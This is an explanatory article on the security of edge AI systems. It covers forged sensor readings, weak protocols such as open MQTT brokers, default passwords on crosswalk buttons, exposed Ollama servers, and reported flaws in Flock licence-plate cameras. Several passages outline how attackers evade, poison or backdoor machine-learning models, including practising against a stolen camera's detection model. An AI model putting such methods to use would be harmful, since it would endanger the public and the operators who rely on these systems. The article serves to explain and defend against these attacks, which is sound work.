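# Security threats to AI models at the network edge: weak protocols, impersonated terminals and manipulation of live data

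## What edge AI is and how it can be attacked

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device producing its data, instead of in a distant data centre. Examples in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidelines on the subject include smartphones with on-device assistants, industrial controllers, drones, smart sensors and medical diagnostic devices. The "edge" is the outer part of the network, where devices interact with people and their physical surroundings. Companies began moving computation towards the edge in the late 1990s, when they placed servers close to internet users so that web pages would load faster. Engineers later applied the same reasoning to sensors and then to machine-learning models.

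A model that runs next to a camera can produce results without waiting for a remote server. It also avoids sending a constant stream of raw video over the network, and it keeps working when the connection drops. Edge devices in a city include roadside cameras, electricity meters and traffic signal controllers.

### What runs where

A city might want to know when a road is about to freeze. It could fix twenty temperature sensors along the road and put a small computer in a roadside cabinet. Every few minutes, each sensor sends the computer a reading. A model on the computer estimates the risk of ice over the next two hours, and if the risk is high, the computer lights a warning sign and lowers the speed limit. The sensors are terminals, a general term for devices that send data to such a system, including meters, phones and vehicles. The computer in the cabinet is the edge node. A distant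 cloud service, meaning rented computers in a data centre, holds several winters of readings from many roads and occasionally sends the node a new version of the model.

In training, a program works through past examples, in this case old readings paired with a record of whether the road froze, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit. Inference is the use of the trained model, here to estimate the risk of ice from tonight's readings. Training a model from scratch usually takes more computing power than a roadside cabinet can hold, so it tends to happen in the cloud, while inference is light enough to run at the edge.

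*SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security and safety of edge AI, adds a third phase, maintenance. Conditions change after a model is trained (the city resurfaces the road, or a new building shades it), and somebody has to correct the model. At the edge, that means keeping many separate copies up to date, sometimes across several owners. The survey also treats edge and cloud as the two ends of a continuum. A cloud service may train a general model that each node then adjusts on its own data, or a node may run a small model and send the hard cases to the cloud. Most real systems are somewhere in between, and a system that relies on the cloud has the cloud's weaknesses as well.

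### The argument over exposure

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Online data poisoning attack against edge AI paradigm for IoT-enabled smart city* that edge AI is more vulnerable because its hardware has few resources and therefore runs weaker security protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages and check who sent them. (IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday objects with a network connection.) They write that attackers in this setting can "easily masquerade as legitimate user terminals" and attack the model by producing malicious data while the system is running.

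Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 book chapter by Ansari and colleagues for the claim that protocols at the edge are weaker, but they cite nothing for the claim that attackers can easily masquerade as terminals. Their own experiment does not test the second claim, because it begins with an attacker who already controls part of the incoming data. How easy it is to pose as a terminal depends on the particular device and protocol, so no general statement about "the edge" can settle it.

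There are still good reasons to expect trouble. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, a survey of security, privacy and resilience at the edge, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) trace most of them to how these systems are built, beginning with physical access. Unlike a data centre, which has locked doors and staff, the ice-warning cabinet stands beside a road. Someone who opens it may be able to copy the secret keys inside or replace the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device. An attacker may be able to falsify a sensor's readings without opening anything.

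Small devices are also short of memory, processing power and often electricity. Encryption, monitoring for odd behaviour and other standard protections use all three, so a designer who wants a battery to last for years has a motive to leave them out. Sen and Dasgupta suggest putting light protection on the sensors and heavier safeguards on the more capable machines they report to. That seems sensible, and it shows that scarce resources limit the choice of protections but don't rule out protection altogether.

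A city also buys its devices over many years and from several makers, and each product has its own software and its own way of installing patches (corrections for known flaws). Patches therefore arrive late, or not at all once a maker has stopped supporting the product. A device with an unreliable connection may miss patches, and its outages also leave gaps in the central record of its activity. Overlapping roles weaken supervision too. Wingarz and colleagues distinguish the people who use an AI service, those who create the model and those who run the hardware, and observe that these roles blur at the edge, where the user of a wearable device also has to maintain it.

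The design of edge systems is a reason to expect them to be less secure than cloud systems on average, but it does not show how much less. A well-maintained edge system could easily be safer than a poorly maintained cloud system.

Part of the argument depends little on where the model runs. If the city moved its ice model to the cloud, the same twenty sensors would still stand beside the road, and a forged reading would still be false when it reached the data centre. But the cloud is a better place to check readings. It has the computing power for strong protocols, and its operators can monitor access and results continuously. It can also compare one road's readings with those from every other road in the region, whereas an edge node that receives only its own sensors' readings has less to check them against.

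The edge has some security advantages. Data that stays near its source crosses fewer networks where someone might intercept it, and less of it collects in any one place that might attract attackers. Wingarz and colleagues call centralised AI a "single point of failure". If the cloud service goes down or an intruder gets into it, every customer is affected, whereas a broken roadside cabinet affects only one road.

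The strength of that last protection depends on how alike the cabinets are. In October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration systems across France. The Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets* reported that about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets lost fridges or freezers. Temperatures rose to about 50°C for some six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), and one chain put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. These systems did not use AI, but they ran on similar hardware in a similar position, with small networked computers at hundreds of sites each controlling something physical.

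A fault in one freezer cabinet would normally have affected only that cabinet, but many of the shops, though they belonged to competing chains, used refrigeration software from the same Danish company, Danfoss. Danfoss said that most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told shops to reconnect their refrigerators only through a protected network, install firmware updates and change passwords. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reported that ANSSI also ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings.

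Edge devices that share a flaw can all fail together. Mixed hardware from many makers is harder to maintain, but a single flaw can disable a uniform fleet at once. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. An edge system that gets its models from the cloud has such a server, so decentralisation leaves a version of the cloud's single point of failure in place and adds many smaller ones.

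Describing edge AI as "more vulnerable" conflates how easily an attacker can break into one device with how much damage the break-in causes. The case that edge devices are easier to break into is fairly strong, but the damage depends on what the devices share.

### Three kinds of false sender

Suppose an attacker wants to keep the ice warning off on a freezing night. The road surface is at −2°C, so the attacker needs the node to accept a false reading of 6°C. That reading can come from any of three senders, and which defences work depends on the sender.

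- An unchecked sender has no credential, that is, no password, key or certificate by which a device proves who it is. It needs none, because the node accepts any message in the right format.
- A sender with a stolen credential presents a key or password that belongs to a real sensor and that the attacker has taken or copied.
- A lying terminal is one of the city's own sensors, with its own valid credential, which sends false data because its owner or an intruder makes it do so.

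A sender masquerades when the node accepts it as a legitimate terminal and it is not one, either because the node does not check its identity or because it uses a stolen credential. A terminal that sends false data under its own identity is not masquerading.

The standard defence is authentication, which means checking a credential before accepting a device or a message. In one common arrangement, each sensor shares a secret key with the node. The sensor uses the key and each reading to calculate a short code, which it sends with the reading. The node repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can still write a message that reads 6°C, but cannot produce the matching code. The node would also detect a change to a real sensor's reading in transit, because the code would no longer match. A counter or time stamp inside the message lets the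 node detect a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine reading on a mild afternoon and sends it again at midnight.

Authentication stops unverified senders, provided that the city has switched it on. If a node doesn't check who is sending data, a single attacker can send false readings and also pose as many separate participants, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Comparing the sensors with one another then helps little, because one laptop may be posing as most of them.

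The result is less certain if the attacker has unscrewed a sensor and copied its key, because the codes from the laptop are then correct and pass the node's check. Any further protection depends on how the city manages its keys. Copying a key is much harder if the chip uses it internally and never releases it. If every sensor has a different key, the thief can impersonate only one sensor rather than twenty, and a key that expires soon is useful to a thief for less time. A node may also detect that one sensor seems to be sending two conflicting readings at the same moment. If a whole product line has the same fixed password or key built into its firmware, an attacker who steals it from one device has the credential for all of them. The Canadian guidelines tell organisations to remove such embedded credentials.

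Authentication does not stop a genuine terminal from sending misleading data. If an attacker warms the air around a temperature sensor, the sensor measures the warm air and sends the reading with a valid authentication code. Attestation, a hardware-backed proof that a device is running the software it should, helps when an attacker has replaced the firmware, but not when the software is intact and the attacker has changed the conditions being measured.

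Something like this appears to have happened at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris in April 2026. The betting site Polymarket was using readings from the airport's weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of 15 April, as the day cooled, the recorded temperature rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump of about 4°C occurred on 6 April. Bets on the two days totalled about 1.4 million US dollars, and one trader made more than 21,000 dollars on the second day. Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system.

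*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, 2026) reports that weather enthusiasts on a French forum suspected someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, though the exact cause had not been confirmed at the time. If they were right, the culprit needed no password or knowledge of any protocol, and the station would have authenticated itself correctly throughout.

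Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged the temperature jumps to Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches that station closely because his company certifies weather-related insurance for clients at the airport. He pointed out that humidity had plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose. The evidence came from the readings themselves and how well they fit with other data, not from a check on who had sent them. Sen and Dasgupta recommend building in such comparisons by placing several sensors over the same area, so that each can expose a fault in the others. In the icy road example, nineteen readings near −2°C would cast doubt on one of 6°C.

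The method will reject some true readings if its rule is strict, because a real sensor can differ from its neighbours for harmless reasons, such as a patch of sun. If the rule is loose, a patient attacker can falsify readings by half a degree at a time. The method also needs neighbouring sensors, and many places have only one sensor.

### A wrong decision or a wrong model

What a false reading does once the node has accepted it depends on whether it arrives at inference or in training.

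At inference, the false 6°C reading goes into a finished model, the model returns a low risk of ice, and the sign stays dark. The consequences on the road may be terrible, but the model is unchanged, and its warnings are sound again when true readings return the next evening. Researchers use the term evasion for feeding a finished model an input made to produce a wrong output, without altering the model. In the crude form, the input is a false number, and the model may be working exactly as its makers intended. Sen and Dasgupta point out that an attacker can distort a system's conclusions through its input stream without compromising the model at all. The subtler form uses an adversarial example, an input with small, carefully chosen changes that a person would hardly notice but that exploit the model's quirks and push it into error. Altered traffic signs are the usual illustration.

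(The vocabulary is treacherous here. Wingarz and colleagues use "inference attacks" as a heading that also covers attempts to find out what was in a model's training data, or to steal the model outright. Those are attacks on secrecy, and they do not depend on a false sender.)

False data in training does a different kind of harm, called data poisoning, because it changes the model itself. Suppose that through the autumn an attacker feeds in readings that pair low temperatures with a dry, safe road. The training program adjusts the model to fit them, as it would any other examples, and the model learns to classify cold nights as safe. It then gives wrong answers even when the readings are accurate and the attacker has stopped sending false ones.

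Wingarz and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into untargeted ones, which lower a model's overall performance, and targeted ones, which degrade its answers for a few chosen classes of input and barely affect the rest. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because an operator who checks only overall accuracy will see little change. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker planted during training.

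If the cloud does all the training and the node only runs the finished model, a false terminal on the icy road can cause bad decisions there but cannot directly change the model. To poison it, the false readings would have to reach the cloud, get through any data cleaning by the operators and be used in the next round of training. If they did, the next update would spread the damage to every road that uses the model.

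Zhu and colleagues worry about the node that keeps training while it is in use. They contrast offline learning with online learning. In offline learning, the set of examples is fixed, and the program can go through it repeatedly until the model fits. In online learning, the examples arrive over time, and each batch updates the model once, before the later examples are known. On the icy road, the node would predict the surface temperature an hour ahead, wait for the sensors to report it, and correct the model slightly. Because the node has little memory, it overwrites old readings with new ones, so there may be no stored history that an engineer could use to find out where the model went wrong.

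With online learning, inference and training are barely separate. The same false 6°C reading can suppress tonight's warning and, as the node adjusts its model to match, make tomorrow's slightly less likely. All three kinds of false sender can do this, and the lying terminal can do it even with every security check in place.

The damage from poisoning may not last. In shared training, where many devices contribute to one model, Wingarz and colleagues report that a model can recover by itself once the false data stops, so an attacker has to remain active throughout training or at least in its later stages. A model that never stops learning has no final stage, and clean readings may gradually repair it, but an attacker who still controls a sensor can keep undoing the repair.

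## Weak protocols on small devices

Zhu and colleagues trace the weakness of edge AI to its hardware, because small devices run weak protocols that let false senders in. Engineers can measure the link between hardware and protocols because they know how much memory, time and electricity a strong protocol needs and how much of each a small device has.

### What a secure connection costs

The usual strong protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web pages. A close relative, DTLS, provides similar protection on connections that may lose messages or deliver them out of order. When a road sensor opens a TLS connection to its edge node, the two devices begin with a handshake to agree on a key and identify each other.

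To agree on a key, two devices send each other a number calculated from a secret that each never sends. Each device then combines its secret with the number it received, which gives both the same key. An eavesdropper who records both numbers has no practical way to calculate the key from them.

The node proves its identity by sending a certificate and a digital signature, and the sensor checks both. The certificate is a file in which an authority the sensor trusts confirms that a particular public key belongs to the node. Only the holder of the matching private key could have made the signature. Websites rarely ask visitors for the same proof, but a node has to ask its sensors for it to keep out false senders.

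The handshake requires arithmetic on very large numbers, which is slow on a small chip. Afterwards, the sensor only has to encrypt each reading with the shared key and attach an authentication code, which takes far less computation. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019) puts the computing energy at 150 millijoules for a handshake and 125 nanojoules for each byte sent afterwards. At those rates, one handshake uses as much computing energy as 37,500 messages of 32 bytes, or about 130 days of readings sent every five minutes.

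The energy a device spends on security therefore depends mostly on how often it repeats the handshake. Restuccia, Tschofenig and Baccelli (2020), in *Low-Power IoT Communication Security*, measured handshakes on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers found in sensors and appliances. A handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, drew 63.4 millicoulombs of charge when both sides used certificates. Two AA batteries in series hold roughly 9,000 coulombs, so one handshake a day for ten years would use less than 3% of their charge. A sensor that made a new handshake for every five-minute reading would drain them in about 16 months. The test devices communicated by cable, and a radio would use additional charge.

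The sensor and the node can skip the certificates and the key exchange if someone installs the same secret key in both beforehand. Restuccia and colleagues measured 2.3 millicoulombs for a handshake of this kind, about a twenty-eighth of the charge needed with certificates and a key exchange. However, the city's staff then have to put a different key in every sensor, keep the list of keys safe and replace any key that leaks.

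More recent hardware performs better. Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026), in *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, timed 36 combinations of key-exchange and signature algorithms on four cheap boards, with 1,000 handshakes per combination over a home Wi-Fi network. On the weakest board, the Raspberry Pi Pico W, a conventional combination took a median of 334 milliseconds and used about 10 millijoules above the board's idle consumption. A pairing of newer algorithms, designed to withstand future quantum computers, took only 197 milliseconds on the same board. The Pico W's successor, the Pico 2 W, completed the conventional handshake in 65 milliseconds. Even a third of a second is short enough for a sensor that reports every few minutes and can keep its connection open.

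Software caused some of the slow results. The ESP32, a very common microcontroller with a faster clock than either Pico, took 874 milliseconds for the conventional combination because the encryption library had no code for that key exchange tuned to its type of processor. Memory was a harder limit. The Pico W has 264 KB and ran out in 15 of the 36 combinations. All 15 used the newer signatures.

Gillot and colleagues conclude that computing and energy demands are not the barrier that people assume. However, they turned off a step in their test that a deployed sensor needs, in which the device confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. The boards checked the server's signature but would have accepted a certificate from anyone. The missing step also requires a store of trusted authorities that somebody keeps up to date. The researchers list certificate management over a device's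 life, firmware updates and long-term key storage among the problems they leave unsolved.

Key storage takes little computation, but keeping a key from someone who opens the roadside cabinet may need special hardware.

### Which devices are too small

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, sorts small devices into classes. Bormann, Ersue and Keranen (2014), in *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks*, defined Classes 0 to 2 in a document usually known by its number, RFC 7228. A draft successor of July 2026, by Bormann (2026) and others under the same title, keeps those classes and adds larger ones. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.)

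| Class | Working memory | Program storage | Ability to run secure protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB | Usually needs a larger device to connect on its behalf |
| 1 | about 10 KiB | about 100 KiB | Can run protocols designed for small devices; struggles with ordinary TLS |
| 2 | about 50 KiB | about 250 KiB | Can run most of the protocols that a laptop runs |
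| 3 and 4 | about 100 to 1,000 KiB | about 500 to 2,000 KiB | Can use existing protocols largely unchanged |
| 10 | 16 to 128 MiB | 4 to 16 MiB | Not really constrained; home routers are an example |

Consistent with this table, Restuccia and colleagues found that TLS 1.3 with certificates took about 53 KB of program storage and a peak of about 22 KB of working memory in one widely used library. This is too much for a Class 1 device but fits on a Class 2 device, although the handshake briefly occupies more than 40% of its memory.

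Hardware does force weak protocols on the smallest devices, and these devices are unlikely to disappear. Bormann observes that makers of embedded chips tend to use technical progress to lower prices and power consumption rather than to add computing power. A temperature sensor that costs almost nothing and runs for years on a coin-sized battery may always be too limited to run TLS.

The machine that runs the model can have much more memory. The board that Zhu and colleagues used has 256 MB, about 5,000 times as much as a Class 2 device. The TLS connection that strains a Class 2 device would take up less than 0.01% of that. If a thousand sensors started handshakes at once and each took 22 KB, they would need 22 MB, less than a tenth of the board's memory. A node like this has the hardware to authenticate messages, though there may be other reasons why it accepts them without authentication.

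### Lighter encryption

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised a lightweight cryptography standard for devices at the bottom of the table (NIST, 2025). It contains four algorithms from the Ascon family, which cryptographers from Graz University of Technology, Infineon and Radboud University developed in 2014.

The most useful algorithm for a sensor is Ascon-AEAD128, which encrypts a reading and produces an authentication code for it. The code can also cover information that must stay readable, such as the sensor's number, which the node needs to look up the right key. The other three algorithms calculate hashes, short fingerprints that change when the data change. A device can use a hash to check that nobody has altered a software update.

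NIST classes all of Ascon as symmetric-key cryptography, which means that the sender and receiver must already share a secret. Ascon reduces the computation needed to encrypt each message, but it doesn't help with key exchange or certificates, which take more. It is useful on a Class 0 or Class 1 device where AES, the usual encryption algorithm, is too slow or too large. If the city installs a separate key in every such sensor, the node can use Ascon to reject senders it cannot verify.

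Ascon may also help against physical attacks. Someone standing next to a roadside device can sometimes recover its key by measuring how much power the chip draws. No algorithm is immune to this, but NIST describes Ascon as easier to protect than many older designs.

### MQTT and the open brokers

Security is often an optional part of a protocol, as it is in MQTT, a common messaging protocol for sensors. Its designers kept it simple so that small devices could run it over poor connections. Terminals that use MQTT connect to a broker, a program that sorts and forwards messages, instead of directly to the edge node. A road sensor publishes each reading to the broker under a topic, which is a label such as the name of the road. The edge node subscribes to the topic, and the broker forwards every message that arrives under it.

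This lets a city add a sensor without reconfiguring the node, but it also makes the node rely on the broker to reject false senders. If anyone can publish under the road's topic, a forged reading of 6°C looks like any other.

An MQTT broker turns away unauthorized devices only if the operator has configured it to do so. According to *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026), brokers in their default configuration often accept anonymous connections. MQTT has a field for a user name and password but no encryption of its own. *TLS Beyond the Broker* (2021) explains that these credentials travel in plain text, where an eavesdropper can copy them, unless the operator adds TLS. *Security assessment of common open source MQTT brokers and clients* (2023) notes that access control lists, which set out who may publish or read each topic, are not part of the MQTT standard. Without such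 a list, a sensor with a valid password could publish readings under another sensor's topic.

Researchers have measured how many operators leave these protections off by scanning the public internet for MQTT brokers and trying to connect to them. *Missed Opportunities* (2022) found 312,323 brokers, of which 255,857 (82%) had no access restrictions. The share was 28% among brokers that used TLS and 84% among the rest. These percentages imply that only about 4% of the brokers used TLS.

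Other counts of open brokers differ. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (2024) started with 2022 data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and sorted brokers by the code they returned to a connection attempt. The codes from 12,071 brokers, or 4.8%, indicated that they checked user names and passwords. The other 95% were not necessarily all open, because some may have refused the connection for different reasons. *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* cites an analysis of about 425,000 brokers in which 59% accepted direct connections from strangers.

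The figures for encryption vary even more. *Security assessment of common open source MQTT brokers and clients* reports a Shodan search that returned 154,632 devices on the port for unencrypted MQTT and only 42 on the port for encrypted MQTT. *Missed Opportunities* implies roughly 12,000 encrypted brokers. The gap is so wide that Shodan probably missed most of the encrypted brokers.

Even by the lowest estimate, hundreds of thousands of brokers were open to anyone. Some were probably experiments or public demonstrations, and being able to connect to a broker does not prove that a stranger could publish false readings to anything important. The scans also miss brokers on private networks, where a careful city would keep its brokers.

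Limited hardware cannot explain most of these weaknesses. The broker usually runs on a larger machine than the sensors, and checking a password takes it almost no computation. Sending a password requires little more than a few extra bytes from a sensor. TLS demands more of the sensors, so a shortage of memory might explain some of the missing encryption, but it does not explain why brokers accept connections without a password.

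### The talking crosswalks

On 12 April 2025, pedestrians in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, pressed crosswalk buttons and heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The voices were AI-generated, but the buttons ran no AI model. The incident is relevant because the buttons, like many terminals in edge AI systems, are small networked devices on public streets.

These buttons speak to tell blind people when to wait and when to cross. LFLegal (2025), the website of a disability-rights law practice, pointed out that the prank had removed those messages. The cities and Caltrans, California's transport department, then turned the sound off while they dealt with the problem.

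A four-digit code protected the buttons. Anyone could download the maker's app from an app store, stand near a button and connect to it by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, but the app then asked for the code. Hernandez reported in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that Caltrans had never changed the passwords set by the manufacturers, according to emails the Palo Alto Daily Post obtained under California's public-records law. Older signals were not hacked, apparently because changing their recordings required opening a locked box.

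That finding covers only the buttons Caltrans owned, which were the ones in Menlo Park, according to the Mountain View Voice. Redwood City said people had gained access to the maker's app but did not explain how they got past the code, and Palo Alto declined to comment. The maker, Polara, said its systems had not been compromised and the intruders had used "valid credentials", which would fit a default password. All three cities probably had the same problem, but the public evidence establishes it only for Menlo Park.

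Even a changed code would have been weak, because four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and a program trying one per second would get through them all in under three hours. Polara later added a lockout after two attempts, stricter password requirements and an option to turn off the wireless connection, none of which needed a more powerful chip.

Even after the publicity, newly installed crosswalk units in Denver began to play unauthorised messages in 2026. Bitdefender (2026), a security company, cites local reports that the intruders again used factory-default credentials.

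### Language models open to the internet

Caltrans left an unsafe default in place, while Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has a safe default that owners change. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

In January 2026 two security research groups, SentinelLABS and Censys, published a count of machines left open in this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. This is a cumulative total, much larger than the number open at any one time. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared persistently and accounted for most of the observations.

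Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier snapshot, gives a better idea of how many servers were exposed at one moment: about 10,600. Censys sent each server two harmless questions, and around 1,500 responded to at least one, so a stranger can't always use a server that is visible from the internet.

Strangers who can use an exposed server may be able to do more than generate text for free. Nearly half of the hosts in the larger study advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, missing authentication and exposure to the internet the most serious risk it found. The scans recorded what the servers advertised and did not show that anyone had misused the tools.

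Only some of these machines count as edge AI. By one classification, large cloud companies hosted 32% of the machines and telecom or home networks another 32%. They all have plenty of computing power. The most common models on them had between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a computer that can run such a model can easily handle passwords and TLS.

### Unaffordable, switched off or impossible to maintain

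A device may lack protection because its hardware cannot run it, because somebody left it off, or because nobody can keep it working over the years. Most of the evidence here points to protection left off, as with the crosswalks, the Ollama servers and at least the brokers that require no password. This fault is not specific to small devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reported in November 2026 that two researchers had found a default password on the central login servers of two car brands and used that access to take over a test account and start a car.

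There is less evidence on poor maintenance, but it is solid. TechRadar's *Expert finds this £3 Temu Wi-Fi extender is full of security issues* describes a device with a hidden administrator account whose password is the same on every unit running that software. The owner can change the visible password but not the hidden one. Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers, which carry cameras and use AI to map gardens, shared an administrator password across thousands of machines. They run Linux, a full operating system, so they could easily have supported a more secure login. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that firmware updates reset the mowers to the same weak password, so an owner who changed it would have lost the change at the next update. Yarbo has since said it is giving each mower its own credentials.

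Measurements so far suggest that only the smallest sensors lack the resources for protections such as TLS. But internet scans find only machines that have an internet address, and a Class 0 sensor that communicates only with a nearby gateway does not have one. Reporters also write about default passwords more readily than about memory limits. There may be many more devices too small for TLS than these cases suggest.

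Labour can also make protection unaffordable. A chip can perform a handshake in a third of a second, but a city with 5,000 sensors needs people to issue 5,000 keys, renew them, and revoke the key of every sensor that goes missing. The cost of that work is probably a bigger reason that protection stays switched off than the price of the chips.

### What the rules require of makers

ETSI EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute first published in 2020, addresses default passwords and missing updates. It bans universal default passwords, so once a device is in use, its password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. Makers may not build critical keys into the software, and they must provide a way to report flaws. The standard makes allowances for devices too small to update, but their makers should explain why updates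 are impossible and design the product so that its owner can isolate it from the network and replace the hardware.

The standard is voluntary, but its password rule has been compulsory for consumer products under British law since April 2024. The standard was not written for street equipment such as crosswalk buttons.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and broader. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, including industrial equipment, with exceptions for products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then come with secure default settings, control access, and protect sensitive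 data with up-to-date encryption. Makers must also deal with security flaws for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

Both sets of rules apply to manufacturers, so they do little about an owner who opens a safely configured server to the internet. The Act's main requirements also don't cover products on the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A European city that installed roadside sensors in 2025 can keep them as they are, and street equipment often stays in use for a decade or more.

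## Licence-plate cameras taken apart: Flock Safety, 2025 and 2026

Flock Safety is an American company that leases roadside cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhoods. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and customers can search the records for a licence plate. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* reports that 7,000 police agencies are customers. It also cites an estimate by DeFlock, a volunteer mapping project, that more than 100,000 Flock cameras are in use in the United States. Flock does not publish the number of cameras.

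These cameras are much more powerful than road sensors. Their processors resemble those in midrange smartphones, and according to Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), they encrypt their transmissions with TLS. Hardware limits therefore do little to explain the flaws revealed in 2025 and 2026. Many of those flaws involve secrets and old software inside the camera, which anyone who obtains a camera can look for.

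### What the camera does and what the servers do

A passing vehicle triggers a burst of photographs, typically about 28 and sometimes more than 100. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) reports that the camera varies the exposure so that some pictures capture the plate clearly and others the surroundings. A detection model on the camera then marks vehicles, people, bicycles and possible licence plates. The camera crops the useful parts and uploads them over the mobile network. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* reports that the camera also uploads the original images.

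The model on the camera finds plates but apparently does not read them. Flock's servers seem to read the plates and identify the vehicle's colour, make and model. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) qualifies this with "presumably", since the journalists examined a camera but not a server. If the plate is on a "hot list" of vehicles that may be connected to crimes, Flock's system alerts the police.

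A Flock camera is thus a terminal and an edge node in one housing, with a second stage of AI in the cloud. The first stage, which detects plates, runs on the camera, so an attacker who wants a car to pass unrecorded can steal a camera and use it to practise trying to fool the detection model. If the model misses the plate, the servers may never receive a cropped image of it to read, although the original images might give them a second chance. To make the system misread a plate it has detected, an attacker must fool the cloud model, and stealing a camera gives no access to that model.

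An attacker does not have to fool either model to plant a record of a car that was never there. The servers cannot check what was on the road, so if they accept an upload because it comes with a real camera's credentials, a photograph of the right plate taken anywhere would be enough. This would be masquerading with a stolen credential, and preventing it depends heavily on how well the camera protects its credentials.

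(There is also a method that needs no computer. A criminal who screws a copy of someone else's plate onto a similar car will get a false record from a camera that is working perfectly.)

### Gaines's second-hand devices

The security researcher Jon Gaines contacted Flock in March 2025 about flaws in its devices. In May, Flock published an alert listing four types of flaw, including built-in credentials and a debug interface, a connection engineers use to inspect and control a device during development. Flock judged the severity and likelihood of an attack to be low, and saw no need at that time to repair cameras already in use.

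*Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) set out the full research on 5 November and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Gaines had used second-hand marketplaces to buy gunshot detectors, plate readers and the "compute boxes" that run AI for them. A revised version six days later raised the count to 51. Of these, 22 had a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws, and another eight were waiting for one.

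NIST's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail* records that the app handling the camera feed on several Flock models offers administrative functions without authentication. An attacker on the same local network could restart the camera, read its logs or run commands on it. Running commands is the most serious of these, because it may let the attacker change the camera's software, including its detection model.

The GCVE database rates this flaw critical because an attacker needs no account, no special skill and no help from a user. The rating also assumes that the attack can come from any network. It may therefore be too high, since the description mentions only the local network, which a camera on a pole normally shares with few other devices.

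A second entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59406*, describes a login secret that Flock had left readable inside another app, which was installed on two types of plate reader and a compute box. Anyone with a copy of the app could extract the secret. The flaw has a medium severity rating of 6.2 out of 10.

Flock's security chief, Chris Castaldo, gave the company's fullest answer to Gaines in March 2026. Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, calls the findings "legitimate" but of low severity, and writes that Flock's own staff had already found all of them and had either fixed them or scheduled the work for 2025. Castaldo adds that the camera Gaines studied had never gone to a customer and had missed the updates that a camera installs automatically when it registers with Flock's cloud. Had Gaines let it connect, most of the findings would have disappeared. (Castaldo also says that Gaines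 acquired the camera illicitly, which is hard to square with Gaines's account of buying devices second-hand.)

The argument about updates is reasonable, because a stored device is a poor guide to devices in use. In *Trust Me, Bro*, a rebuttal on a website that campaigns against Flock, van Pelt objects that the makers of the operating system and the chip had stopped issuing patches by 2021, so the camera could not have received any from them. Castaldo answers that Flock writes the necessary patches itself. Neither had a camera from the street to offer as evidence, but one became available six months later.

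### Condor cameras open to anyone

Flock also makes the Condor, a camera that can turn, tilt, zoom and automatically follow people. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of them were open to the internet without a password. Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, discovered the problem and worked on it with Gaines. They found many of the cameras through Shodan, the search engine for connected devices.

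Visitors could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read log files and change settings. In Bakersfield, California, a reporter stood under one of the cameras and watched himself live on a phone, while colleagues hundreds of miles away watched too. In Brookhaven, Georgia, the journalists saw a camera zoom in on a man on rollerblades, and minutes later they saw him on another open camera further along the path.

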